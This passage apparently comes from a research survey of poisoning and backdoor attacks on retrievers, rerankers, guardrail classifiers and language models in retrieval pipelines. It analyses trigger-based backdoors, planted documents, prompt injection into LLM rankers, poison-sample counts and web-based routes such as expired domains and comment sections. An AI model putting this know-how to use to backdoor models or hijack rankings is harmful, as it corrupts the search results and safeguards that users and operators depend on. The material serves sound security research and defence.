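Developers get negatives from two sources. In-batch negatives are the right passages for the other queries in the same training batch. They cost nothing extra, but most are about a different subject and therefore easy to rule out. Hard negatives are passages that BM25 ranks highly for the query but that don't contain the answer, much like the non-relevant passages in the standard training of a BERT reranker. Long and colleagues varied the mixture on WebQuestions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google, with these results for the top five:

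| Negatives per query | Queries with errors that returned an attacker's passage | Clean queries that returned one | Clean queries that returned a right passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 127 in-batch | 3.5% | 0.1% | 51.1% |
| 127 in-batch, 128 hard | 12.5% | 0.3% | 59.7% |
| 63 in-batch, 64 hard | 10.3% | 0.3% | 60.9% |
| 63 in-batch without poisoned passages, 64 hard | 50.1% | 7.2% | 58.0% |
| 128 hard | 59.9% | 14.5% | 60.2% |

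Hard negatives made the retriever perform better but also made it easier to attack. The researchers' explanation is that hard negatives are almost all free of errors, whereas a batch with 20% poisoned pairs contains many passages with errors. In the first row, about 25 of the 127 negatives would have them. Errors reveal the right passage if it is the only candidate that contains them, but not if several candidates do. The researchers tested this in the fourth row by removing the poisoned passages from the in-batch negatives, and the success rate rose from 10.3% to 50.1%.

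A small calculation suggests that the difficulty of the negatives matters too. Add a weight *g* to the score whenever the query and the passage both contain errors, and let *τ* be 1. For a poisoned pair, one training step with learning rate *η* changes this weight by

$$\Delta g = \eta \sum_{p\ \text{without errors}} P(p\mid q)$$

The backdoor therefore grows in proportion to the probability that the model still gives to error-free wrong passages. Suppose the right passage scores 3 and the only negative is a hard one that scores 2.5. The negative gets a probability of 0.38. If the only negative were instead an in-batch passage about garden hoses that scored −4, it would get 0.0009. The hard negative strengthens the backdoor about 400 times as fast, because the model still scores it close to the right passage and the errors help separate the two. This fits another result from Long and colleagues,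 in which removing the poisoned passages raised the success rate only from 3.5% to 8.4% with in-batch negatives alone.

Training on hard negatives alone also made the retriever return the attacker's passages for 14.5% of the clean queries. In such training, a passage with errors hardly ever appears as a wrong answer, so nothing stops the model from learning to treat errors as a sign of relevance in general. The backdoor then works partly like the one in the reranker. That makes the attack stronger, but also easier for a developer to notice in the results of ordinary searches.

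The same reasoning suggests that the link between errors in a query and errors in a passage would weaken if enough of the unpoisoned training queries contained errors, though the experiment didn't test this. Real search logs contain many such queries, and training would pair them with well-written passages.

Rewriting each query with a language model worked well as a defence. In a smaller collection, with 100 marked passages among 210,000, paraphrasing by ChatGPT cut the attack's success rate for the top five results from 6.6% to 0.1%, about the same as for clean queries. Long and colleagues object that developers would have to expect the attack and that a paraphrase may change a query's meaning. The first objection is somewhat weaker now because agents that search for users write many queries themselves, for reasons unrelated to security.

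### Poisoned updates and published retrievers

In federated learning, several organisations train one model without sharing their data. For example, a group of hospitals might train a ranking model to search patient records. Each participant trains a copy on its own users' clicks and sends the new weights to a server, which averages them. *An Analysis of Untargeted Poisoning Attack and Defense Methods* (Wang and Zuccon, 2023) applies poisoning to a ranking model trained this way. A malicious participant can click on irrelevant results or alter the weights directly. Both attacks make the ranking worse for everyone, without planting a trigger.

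In simulations with ten participants, two attackers could do significant damage with false clicks if the honest users clicked somewhat carelessly. More attackers were needed if the honest users clicked only on relevant results. The strongest attack on the weights did more harm than false clicks, even when the server used a defence. The defences that Wang and Zuccon tested limit the influence of updates that differ from the rest. One of them, Krum, keeps only the update closest to the others. In most settings, Krum helped against false clicks from 20% or more of the participants, but it lowered search quality when nobody attacked, because it also discards what honest participants have learned.

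Since 2025, much of the work on retriever backdoors has assumed an attacker who publishes a finished model for others to download. *DisarmRAG* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026), first posted in August 2025, altered a retriever to return the attacker's text for chosen questions. The retriever's performance on standard retrieval tests changed by less than 1%.

Xu and colleagues, whose attack on answer quality appeared in the previous section, also trained a retriever to return one particular document. The trigger was the word "author" in the user's question, and the document was an ordinary article about Pavia Cathedral that was already in the collection, so the attacker didn't need to mark or plant anything there. An agent wrote a new query for each of several search rounds, but the system attached the original question to every query, so the trigger was always present. For 99.8% to 100% of the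 questions with the trigger, the article was among the top three results in every round. For questions without it, the article appeared in 1.8% to 2.7% of searches.

These rates are far higher than those for attacks triggered by grammatical errors, but the attacker had far more control, including over the training procedure. The trigger was a single fixed word instead of 27 kinds of error, and the retriever had to learn only one target. The results do not show that an attacker who can only edit training data would do as well.

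If the trigger is an ordinary word, users will also type it by accident. Xu and colleagues tested a version of the attack that returned irrelevant passages on 90 unaltered questions containing "author". The answers' F1 score was 13.9 to 34.7 points lower than with the original retrievers. Further training on clean data did not undo this version of the attack. On triggered questions that required several documents, F1 was 25.6 before five passes over 27,500 clean examples and 25.5 afterwards.

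## Whether a planted document survives a whole retrieval pipeline

A planted document does no harm until it changes an answer. For that, the retriever must pick one of its chunks, the reranker must keep the chunk, and the language model must use it. The chance that all three happen is

$$P(\text{wrong answer}) = P(\text{retrieved})\cdot P(\text{kept}\mid\text{retrieved})\cdot P(\text{used}\mid\text{kept})$$

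A sound reranker lowers the middle factor, the probability that a planted chunk gets through reranking. A backdoored reranker raises it to nearly 1 for any chunk that contains the trigger, so the lower the probability was before, the more protection the operator loses.

### What chunking does to a planted text

Attackers who use older methods tune a planted text as a whole until its embedding resembles that of the target query. A system that splits documents never compares the query with the whole text, only with its chunks. Nie and colleagues measure what is left after the split with a signal retention rate:

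$$\mathrm{SRR} = \frac{\max_{c\,\in\,\phi(D)} s_r(q,c)}{s_r(q,D)}$$

Here *D* is the planted document, *φ* is the rule for splitting it into chunks, and $s_r$ is the retriever's similarity score. If the whole document scores 0.80 against the query and its best chunk scores 0.24, the rate is 0.30.

The researchers computed the rate for three published attacks using 100 documents. With chunks of 128 characters, the median was 0.319 for PoisonedRAG, 0.343 for The RAG Paradox and 0.297 for Joint-GCG. They set the survival threshold at 0.70, the level at which rerankers reliably moved a chunk into the final selection. Every document from the three attacks fell below it.

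A 128-character chunk holds about 20 words, roughly one sentence. With 512-character chunks, the medians were about 0.39 higher, between 0.68 and 0.74. About half of the documents would then pass the threshold, so the damage depends heavily on very small chunks.

The median for PoisonedRAG is also hard to explain. Nie and colleagues themselves say that this attack puts the target question into the planted document. Most questions fit into 128 characters, so one chunk should contain all or most of the question and score about as high as the whole document. The rate should then be near 1, not 0.319. The general problem is still real. *Confundo* (2026), which presents another attack, also reports that earlier methods often overlooked how document processing breaks up a planted text.

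### Why a reranker prefers a passage that answers the question

Suppose a planted page about fan heaters opens with two sentences on how they work and then adds, "It can safely stay on all night." If the pipeline splits the page after the second sentence, the heater's name and the safety claim end up in different chunks. An embedding of the whole page could reflect both, but the reranker scores each chunk separately and was trained to prefer passages that answer the query. Both chunks would probably rank below a sentence in which the fire service names the heater and says whether to leave it on.

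Nie and colleagues ran the three attacks, and one of their own, first on a system with only a retriever and then on one with chunking and reranking. These are the attack success rates with GPT-4o as the language model and questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries:

| Attack | Retriever only | Chunking, retriever and reranker |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 88.20% | 13.25% |
| The RAG Paradox | 90.17% | 15.13% |
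| Joint-GCG | 94.33% | 32.16% |
| Nie and colleagues' attack | 92.81% | 92.19% |

The attack adjusts the text to score well with both a retriever and a reranker, and to keep working when the text is split in several different ways. The attacker needs a reranker similar to the victim's to test the text against. When the attack did not optimize for the reranker's score, its success rate fell from 92.19% to 55.8%.

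Removing the reranker term lowered success to 55.8%. The paper calls this the largest loss from removing any one term, but its results show a larger one, to 43.4%, without the term that keeps each chunk coherent. Cutting the reranker term's weight to a quarter of its normal value lowered success to 45.3%, which is even harder to reconcile because removing the term altogether did less harm. The reranker term clearly helps the attacker, but these figures don't show by how much. Even 55.8% is well above what the older attacks achieved, so chunks that make sense on their own account for much of the improvement.

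### How much a sound reranker stops by itself

The table above adds chunking and reranking in one step. Qian (2026), in *SilentRetrieval*, measured the reranker's effect separately. The planted documents were about 100 tokens long, so they didn't need chunking. Each of 3,452 questions had one planted document in a collection of 361,000 Wikipedia passages, and the language model read the top five results.

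Reranking with a small cross-encoder (22 million parameters) lowered the share of questions with the planted document in the top five from 76.8% to 62.4%, and attack success fell from 57.5% to 46.8%. Larger rerankers kept out somewhat more planted documents. The planted document reached the top ten for 84.6% of questions without a reranker, 73.2% with the small one, and 68.4% with one ten times as large.

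Dividing attack success by the top-five rate gives the last factor in the formula, provided that every success required the document to be in the top five:

$$\frac{57.5}{76.8}\approx 0.75, \qquad \frac{46.8}{62.4}=0.75$$

Once a planted document reached the language model, it changed the answer three times out of four, with or without a reranker, so the reranker helped only by keeping planted documents from reaching the model. Qian then tuned the documents against a reranker of the same kind, which raised the top-ten rate from 73.2% to 79.4% and reversed slightly more than half of the drop the reranker had caused.

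This attack thus lost about 11 percentage points to a reranker, while the three older attacks lost between 62 and 75 to chunking and reranking together. The planted text probably explains the difference. Qian started from the passage the retriever already ranked first for the question and kept the wording fluent, so the reranker received a coherent passage on the right subject.

*VerTox* trained small language models to rewrite the best honest passage for a query so that the facts were wrong but the text still ranked high. It tested the results on RankLLaMA, an unpoisoned cross-encoder built from a large language model. Averaged over eight datasets, the false passages ranked first for 58% to 68% of queries, depending on which small model wrote them. Passages made by swapping individual words or by altering embeddings ranked first for at most 1%. The four retrievers in the same comparison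 ranked the false passages first more often, for 74% to 89% of queries.

RankLLaMA was therefore the hardest of the five models to fool, but it still failed on most queries. It did best where the genuine passage answered the question directly and concisely, because that left a planted one little room to score higher. A reranker estimates relevance, and a false answer can be just as relevant as a true one. It filters out text that reads badly or doesn't address the question, including the text produced by many older attacks.

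*Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* supports this reading. It presents a new attack that makes very small changes to convincing false documents to get them past the reranker. The attack can succeed with a single planted document.

### Seven attacks followed from retriever to answer

Attackers may also edit a document that is already in the collection. A seller, for instance, can add text to a product page so that a shopping assistant recommends the product. Researchers earlier reported success rates of around 80% for the strongest of these attacks, but they gave the edited page directly to the language model. *Can It Reach the Generator?* repeats seven of the attacks in a full pipeline, where the edit can also change whether the system finds the page.

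The test used 200 Amazon product searches for each of two retrievers. The retriever picked ten products, a language model (Qwen3-8B) reordered them, and the same model then read the top five and recommended three. The attacked product started in tenth place. The figures below are averages over the two retrievers. For the last column, the researchers skipped retrieval and placed the edited product among the ten candidates.

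| Attack | In the retriever's top ten | In the reranker's top five | Recommended | Recommended when retrieval is skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instruction | 59.3% | 20.5% | 14.8% | 43.5% |
| CORE, written as a review | 92.3% | 61.3% | 46.8% | 55.0% |
| CORE, written as reasoning | 94.8% | 67.5% | 53.5% | 49.5% |
| TAP | 88.3% | 43.0% | 40.3% | 56.8% |
| SRP | 76.8% | 4.8% | 1.0% | 2.3% |
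| RAF | 76.8% | 4.0% | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| STS | 71.3% | 2.3% | 0.8% | 1.3% |

A language model writes and refines the added text in the two CORE attacks and TAP, while SRP, RAF and STS use the model's gradients to search for effective tokens. The paper concludes that four of the seven attacks largely fail before they reach the generator. The last column suggests a different explanation for the three gradient attacks, which had almost no effect even when the researchers guaranteed the product a place among the candidates. Retrieval therefore can't explain their failure.

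The pipeline did stop one attack, the fixed instruction. The added text diluted the product description, and the retriever dropped the product from its top ten in about four cases out of ten. By contrast, the reasoning version of CORE did slightly better in the full pipeline than with retrieval skipped, because its text repeats the shopper's query and retrievers rank such text higher.

The reranker in this experiment helped the attackers. When retrieval was skipped, adding the reranker raised the average recommendation rate by 16.5 points, because it moved the edited products up the list. Passing on only the top five reduced that gain by 4.6 points. The small cross-encoder in Qian's test had the opposite effect, so adding a reranker can either help or hinder an attack.

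The study covers only product search, and one model did both the reranking and the recommending. The texts were short, just a title and some bullet points, so the study did not involve chunking.

Guardrail classifiers were little help in screening product pages. Llama Guard 4 caught about 6% of the pages edited with CORE, and Qwen3Guard caught fewer than 1%, as calculated from their published scores. A small classifier that the researchers fine-tuned on attacks from 104 queries caught nearly all of them. However, at a realistic ratio of one attacked page to nine clean ones, about 29% of the pages it flagged were clean. The researchers also tested it on the same seven attacks it had learned from. Retraining it on newly caught attacks would make it vulnerable to the same kind of poisoning as Rapid Response.

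### Rerankers that follow instructions in a document

How a language model reranks documents helps explain the promotion of edited products. The model receives the query, several documents and the operator's instructions in one prompt. In the pairwise format it picks the better of two documents, in the setwise format it picks the best of a small set, and in the listwise format it writes out a whole ranking. In all three formats, a document can contain text that looks like an instruction.

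Qian, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Blind Spot*, attribute the weakness to two confusions. The model doesn't reliably separate a document's content from instructions, and when instructions conflict, it may ignore the operator's. They tested two kinds of injected text, neither of which requires poisoned training data. One replaces the ranking task with a different task, and the other keeps the task but redefines what counts as relevant.

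Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, repeated the experiment with more models. They added the injected text to a document that the model had not chosen and counted how often that document became the first choice. Each setwise or listwise trial used four documents. The table shows some of the results on web-search queries.

| Model | Pairwise, new task | Pairwise, new criterion | Setwise, new task | Setwise, new criterion | Listwise, new criterion |
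|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL (3 billion parameters) | 4% | 3% | 6% | 5% | no valid output |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 3% | 73% | 71% | 18% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96% | 8% | 87% | 84% | 38% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96% | 95% | 90% | 96% | 97% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 99% | 71% | 95% | 91% | 99% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1-mini were the most vulnerable and failed in every format. The format mattered more for small models. Either kind of text easily misled Qwen3-8B in the setwise format, but the new criterion almost never worked on it in the pairwise format. Yin and colleagues consider setwise ranking the most vulnerable format overall.

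Larger models were generally more vulnerable, probably because they are better at following instructions, including planted ones. But the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, followed planted instructions to do a new task in 99.9% of pairwise trials, more often than any larger Qwen3 model.

Flan-T5, an older model from Google, resisted both attacks. It is an encoder-decoder model, which processes the whole input in both directions before writing anything. Yin and colleagues suggest that this makes it less sensitive to text at the end of the prompt. They did not test that explanation, and Flan-T5 also differs from the other models in its training data and age. Its 0% result in the listwise format is not evidence of resistance, because it failed to produce valid rankings even without an attack.

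Yin and colleagues also measured the damage to whole rankings with nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is highest when the most relevant documents come first among the top ten. The average over 15 models fell from 0.658 to 0.295. BM25 alone scored 0.506, so an operator would have done better without these rerankers, although Flan-T5's score did not fall. The researchers had put the injected text into every irrelevant candidate, which they describe as unlikely in practice, so a single seller with one edited page could not do this much damage.

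An attacker may not need a backdoor if the reranker is a language model, since a planted instruction may be enough. A BERT cross-encoder only returns a score and is not trained to follow instructions, so poisoning its training data gives the attacker control over the ranking that a planted instruction would not. Planted instructions also have to survive retrieval. In the product test, the fixed instruction got Qwen3-8B to recommend the attacked product in only 14.8% of cases.

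### What a backdoor in the reranker adds

Suppose, as a purely hypothetical figure, that the retriever picks a marked passage as a candidate for 20% of queries. The backdoored reranker from Tong and colleagues' experiment ranked the marked passage first 96.9% of the time. Together these give

$$0.20\times 0.969 \approx 0.194$$

so the passage would reach the top for about 19% of queries. No reranker can promote a passage that the retriever has left out, which makes 20% the ceiling.

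Whether 20% is plausible depends mostly on the size of the collection. If each search picks *k* of *N* passages, the average passage is a candidate in *k*/*N* of searches. With *k* at 100, that is 20% for a collection of 500 passages and 0.01% for a million. One marked passage therefore threatens a small help centre, or searches on one subject, but hardly threatens web search as a whole.

The clean reranker in the same experiment ranked the marked passage first for 0.687% of queries. With the same 20% retrieval rate, the passage would reach the top for 0.14% of queries, so the backdoor multiplies the rate by about 141. This exaggerates the backdoor's effect, because the marked passages in that experiment seem to have been arbitrary, whereas a passage the retriever has picked is usually on the right subject.

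The comparison is very different for a well-written false passage. If the unpoisoned reranker ranked such a passage first in 58% to 68% of cases, as RankLLaMA did, the passage would reach the top for 12% to 14% of queries. The backdoor would raise this to 19%, an increase of roughly half. This comparison is rough because RankLLaMA is a far stronger model than the BERT reranker. Still, it suggests that a backdoor adds little if the attacker can write a convincing false passage for each query, though it helps a great deal when a single passage has to rank first for many queries.

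Chunking also limits the backdoor. If the system splits a planted document, the reranker promotes only the chunk that contains the trigger. When the false claim is in another chunk, the promoted text is harmless.

Multiplying figures from separate experiments can also give a badly wrong estimate. In the product test, the retriever kept 59.3% of the pages with the fixed instruction. With retrieval skipped, the reranker put 69.3% of such pages in its top five. Multiplying the two gives 41%, but in the full pipeline only half that, 20.5%, reached the top five. The reranker's rate has to be measured on pages that the retriever picked, and according to the paper, those tended to rank lower than the pages in the simplified test. The 19% in the example could be wrong for the same reason, since nobody has measured how often a backdoored reranker promotes passages supplied by a real retriever.

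A backdoor could also weaken defences that depend on the reranker. For example, in *Defending RAG Against Knowledge Poisoning Using Cross-Encoder Activation Signals*, Moradi, Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues (2026) propose using the reranker's internal activations to detect planted passages.

The only estimate above for the last factor is the 75% from Qian's experiment. Multiplying 19.4% by that would give wrong answers to about 14.5% of queries. But Qian wrote a separate document for each question, stating a false answer to it. A single marked passage would be off topic for most of the queries it wins, so the last factor would probably be much lower.

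## How many poisoned examples are needed and how they get in

To backdoor a reranker, an attacker must get enough poisoned examples into its training data. The experiment behind the estimates above used 20,000 marked passages, or 10% of the training set. Researchers often report only the percentage, which suggests that an attacker needs ten times as many poisoned examples to corrupt a model trained on ten times as much data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that, for language models, the number of poisoned examples matters far more than their share.

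| Poisoned model | Poisoned examples | Share of training data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reranker (Tong and colleagues) | 20,000 passages | 10% | Marked passage first for 96.9% of queries |
| General-purpose judge (Tong and colleagues) | About 1,000 | 1% | Top score for 81.2% of marked answers |
| Toxicity classifier (Li and colleagues) | 87 | 0.3% | 97.91% of marked toxic comments passed |
| Jailbreak filter (Huang and colleagues) | About 60, from 18 submissions | 1% | 98% of law questions blocked |
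| Language model, 600 million parameters (Souly and colleagues) | 250 documents | 0.0035% of tokens | Gibberish after the trigger |
| Language model, 13 billion parameters (Souly and colleagues) | 250 documents | 0.00016% of tokens | Gibberish after the trigger |

The poisoned shares in the table differ by a factor of more than 60,000, but the numbers of poisoned examples differ by a factor of only about 330. Most of these numbers are not the minimum needed for an attack. Poisoning the reranker may take far fewer than 20,000 passages, since Tong and colleagues tried no lower rate. For the judge, the lowest rate they tried was 1%, which already raised the average score of the attacker's answers from 1.4 to 4.6 out of 5.

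The share of poisoned examples still matters to a developer who checks the data by hand. If 60 of 6,000 examples are poisoned, someone who reads 100 at random has a 63% chance of seeing at least one. If 60 of a million are poisoned, the chance is 0.6%.

### 250 documents among 260 billion tokens

Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of text was about 20 tokens per parameter, or 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. Some of the smaller models got half or twice the standard amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text to make the model write gibberish after a trigger.

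The measure of success was the rise in perplexity, which is roughly how unpredictable each word of the output is. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably damaged. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. 250 poisoned documents were enough for both the smallest and largest models, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

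In these runs, model size and the amount of text mostly grew together. Larger models learn more from each example, which could have hidden some of the dilution of poisoned examples by the extra text. Two further results make this less likely to be the whole explanation. The models trained on half or twice the usual text behaved much like the others of their size. The researchers also continued the training of one 6.9-billion-parameter model, Pythia, with poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. Here the trigger made the model switch from English to German, and the attack's success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had processed. Putting many poisoned examples in the same training batch made the attack less efficient, perhaps because the model then took fewer training steps on poisoned data.

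Fine-tuning is closer to how developers make guardrails and rerankers, and experiments with it gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when they contained a trigger. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. With GPT-3.5-turbo and the switch to German, the attack's success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for all three dataset sizes tested. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and less than 0.1% of the largest.

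The researchers fitted a formula to the Llama results, with *n* for the size of the dataset and *β* for the number of poisoned examples:

$$\text{attack success} \approx 0.86\; n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

To keep the success rate constant while *n* grows, *β* has to rise by the logarithm of the ratio of the two values of ln *n*, divided by ln(1/0.86). Going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 therefore takes

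$$\frac{\ln(5/3)}{\ln(1/0.86)} \approx 3.4$$

more poisoned examples. The formula is a description of the trend and not a law, and Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit. Their version for GPT-3.5-turbo puts 80% success at 32 to 37 poisoned examples, well below the 50 to 90 they report from the experiments.

Another limit of the Llama experiments is that nearly all the clean examples added were harmless instructions, and the number of harmful requests without the trigger always equalled the number with it. A guardrail's training set usually contains many more correctly labelled harmful examples, which might have made the backdoor harder to plant. However, Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) found in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* that about 32 mislabelled examples were enough to backdoor a classifier of harmful biology queries, whether the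 training set had about 8,000, 16,500 or 33,000 examples. The count was of the same order in *MetaBackdoor* (2026), which used input length as the trigger and reports an average success rate of 91% with 90 poisoned examples.

### Why clean data dilutes the poison so little

In the toy guardrail, the poisoning rate set the speed at which the trigger's weight *v* grew. A larger file lowers the rate, but it also makes training longer. Let the file have *N* examples, *n* of them poisoned, and let the developer make *E* passes over it in batches of *B*. Training then takes *EN*/*B* steps, and on average a share *n*/*N* of each batch is poisoned. With learning rate *η* and average error *e* on the poisoned examples, the total change in the weight is

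$$|\Delta v| \approx \eta\cdot\frac{EN}{B}\cdot\frac{n}{N}\cdot e = \frac{\eta\,E\,n\,e}{B}$$

The file size *N* cancels out. For example, 160 poisoned examples make up 1% of a file of 16,000, which takes 500 training steps at a batch size of 32. They make up 0.1% of a file of 160,000, which takes 5,000 steps. With a learning rate of 1, both runs bring *v* to about −4, where the toxic comment in the earlier example reaches the decision boundary.

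According to the same equation, training settings should matter more than the amount of clean data. In Souly and colleagues' tests with GPT-3.5-turbo, lowering the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from about 20 to about 90. Using a hundred times as much clean data had a much smaller effect.

Clean examples can help the attacker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a small set of poisoned examples may fail to plant a backdoor on its own but succeed when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. Suppose every example in a guardrail's training file contains the trigger and is labelled "safe". The model can fit this file by labelling everything safe. If clean examples labelled "unsafe" are added, that no longer works, and the trigger becomes the best explanation for the poisoned labels.

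The cancellation fails if the trigger also occurs in clean data, because the number of counterexamples then grows with the file. In the earlier example of the over-blocking attack on the jailbreak filter, 60 poisoned multiple-choice questions outnumbered the five harmless ones among 3,000 safe queries. With 300,000 safe queries of the same kind, there would be 500 harmless ones, and the toy model's probability that such a question is unsafe would fall from 92% to 60/560, or 11%. A near-constant number of poisoned examples is therefore plausible for rare triggers, but probably not for attacks on common formats or subjects.

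The order of the training examples also matters. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, enough clean training afterwards reduced the attack's success almost to zero. Poisoned examples spread throughout the training file keep reinforcing the backdoor.

### What the simple backdoors leave open

Gibberish and a change of language are easy behaviours to learn. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a more complicated behaviour, such as making an agent take harmful actions only in certain situations, would need more examples. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) studies such backdoors in models that write shell commands, and tracks them through three stages of later training. On ordinary prompts, the poisoned models almost never produced the attacker's output.

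This gap is smaller than it looks for guardrails and rerankers, because a backdoored guardrail only has to give one label and a backdoored reranker only has to raise one score. Both tasks are at least as simple as writing gibberish.

It is also uncertain whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the training that turns a language model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues simulated this training by teaching their poisoned models to answer German questions in English. About 100 examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and in Pythia the rate fell almost to zero. The test favoured the defence because the researchers knew which behaviour to correct. But fine-tuning on labelled examples is often a guardrail's last stage of training, in which case no later training could remove a backdoor planted then.

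### Who sets the labels and picks the examples

Even a large number of poisoned examples may achieve little if the attacker can't control their labels. Tong and colleagues tested three levels of attacker access on their judges, which correspond to text collected from the web, a malicious annotator, and full control of the training data.

The judge was a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, fine-tuned on 100,000 graded answers to give scores from 1 to 5. For the test, a second model answered 80 prompts and put the trigger, a rare word, into every answer. The poisoning rate was nominally 10%.

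| Access | What the attacker controls | Average score before and after poisoning | Rise | Answers given the top score after poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | Text | 1.31 → 2.33 | 1.01 | 1.25% |
| Annotation | Text and labels | 1.35 → 2.96 | 1.61 | 25% |
| Full control | Text, labels and choice of examples | 1.51 → 4.90 | 3.39 | 93.8% |

Before poisoning, no answer got the top score. Out of 80 answers, the last column corresponds to one, 20 and 75.

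The three attacks also differed in the number of marked examples. At the lowest level, the researchers took a random tenth of the data and marked only the answers that already had the top score. The five scores were about equally common, so this produced roughly 2,000 marked examples rather than 10,000. The smaller number may explain some of the gap between the first row and the others.

The number of examples can't explain the rest. An attacker with full control got the top score for 81.2% of answers using about 1,000 examples, while the annotator got it for only 25% using 10,000. About a fifth of the annotator's examples would have had the top score anyway, but the remaining 8,000 or so changed labels are still several times as many as the attacker with full control needed. For this trigger, control over the labels and over which examples to change mattered at least as much as the number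 of examples.

It is less clear how much the choice of examples adds. The toy model predicts almost no difference between the annotator and full control, because 8,000 false labels should be plenty. When the trigger was a writing style, the order reversed: the annotator reached 85% and full control 62.5%. With an unusual sentence structure, the figures were 10% and 87.5%. These large swings suggest some of the differences come from chance in training or from details of the set-up. Web text was more consistently weak, with a success rate of 1.25% for the rare word and zero for the other two triggers.

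### Text planted on the web

The UK AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, a short account of the 250-document result, points out that almost anyone can publish text online. That text enters the training data only if a developer collects it and keeps it.

One way to poison a dataset is to buy expired domains. Some datasets consist of web addresses, and each developer downloads the pages afresh. Carlini and colleagues showed, as Tong and colleagues recount, that someone who buys an expired domain can then decide what later downloads from it contain. The method doesn't work on datasets that include the text itself.

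Poisoned examples could also come from Wikipedia. According to Souly and colleagues, Carlini's team estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, an open training corpus. These figures imply that Wikipedia makes up about 4% of Dolma. In a later version, Dolma 3, it makes up only 0.067% of documents, so the 0.27% estimate may be much too high for current corpora, even allowing for the difference between tokens and documents.

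Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, examined a broader route, the comment sections of ordinary websites. They sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and simulated the comments instead of posting them. About 3.4% of the pages had comments. The software that extracts plain text from web pages kept 71.9% of the planted ones, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters for format, language and quality used for Dolma 3. Together these give

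$$0.034\times 0.719\times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

or about 0.13%, though the paper's introduction puts it at 0.15%. To get 250 poisoned pages into the final corpus, an attacker would have to try about 190,000. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. They also compare the 0.13% with Wikipedia's 0.067%, but that comparison flatters the attack, since it would require an attempt on every page in the crawl.

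Planting text through advertisements did not work at all, because Common Crawl's saved copy of a page leaves out the ad text. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. This rewriting removed gibberish of the kind Souly and colleagues had used, but about two thirds of planted false claims survived.

The poisoned text influenced models, but less after instruction tuning. Graf and colleagues trained models on text that favoured one company over a competitor. With 0.1% of tokens poisoned, a 1.3-billion-parameter model preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of comparisons, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After instruction tuning, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%. The study covers one filtering pipeline, and other developers may filter more or less strictly.

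Planting text on the web is a weak way to poison a guardrail. The text can get into the training data of the language model that the guardrail is built on, but fine-tuning may then weaken its effect. If it gets into the guardrail's labelled examples instead, someone other than the attacker chooses the labels.

### Operation Google

In September 2016, users of the message board 4chan ran a real campaign against a toxicity classifier, after Google had announced Conversation AI, a project to detect online abuse by machine learning. In "Operation Google", they replaced racist slurs with the names of technology companies. The Daily Dot explained that they originally wanted the filter to link "Google" with the slurs, so that the company would censor its own name, rather than to evade the filter. Huang and colleagues carried out the same over-blocking attack against product names ten years later.

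The campaign was small and short, though New Statesman wrote of hundreds of such messages. Hine, Onaolapo and colleagues were already collecting posts from the board for *A Longitudinal Measurement Study of 4chan's Politically Incorrect Forum* when the campaign began. On the first day, "Google" appeared there at more than five times its normal rate, and four days later the burst was over. On Twitter, the campaign's most popular hashtag appeared in 5 of about 3 million sampled tweets on its busiest day. The sample covered 1% of public tweets, so the total that day was probably around 500. This count excludes posts that used the code words without a hashtag.

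*Evolving Hate Speech Online* (Ali, Blackburn and Stringhini, 2025) describes the campaign as a poisoning attack on Perspective, the toxicity classifier that came out of Google's project. The campaign was an attempt at poisoning, but neither study shows that any of the posts entered the training data or changed the classifier.

Choosing a word that is common in harmless posts also weakened the campaign. If 500 abusive posts containing "Google" had entered a training set with 5,000 harmless posts containing it, the toy model would give an otherwise harmless post with the word only a 9% probability of being toxic. Huang and colleagues succeeded with a product name because their set of safe queries was small and presumably mentioned the product only a few times.

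### Annotators, downloaded weights and user reports

Unlike the 4chan users, an annotator controls the label. If ten annotators had split Llama Guard's 10,500 training examples equally, each would have labelled about 1,050, far more than the 60 to 250 poisoned examples in several of the experiments above. But Llama Guard's annotators labelled prompts and responses from elsewhere, so they could not have added a trigger word, only mislabelled texts that already shared some feature, such as a subject.

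Annotators who also write the text have more power. Tong and colleagues cite a dataset for which people wrote instructions to two models and then rated the answers. In their tests, when the attacker had full control, a trigger in the instruction got the top score for 60% of answers, compared with 93.8% for a trigger in the answer. They also point to Chatbot Arena, a public site that had collected about 90,000 votes on models' answers, so 1% would be only 900 votes.

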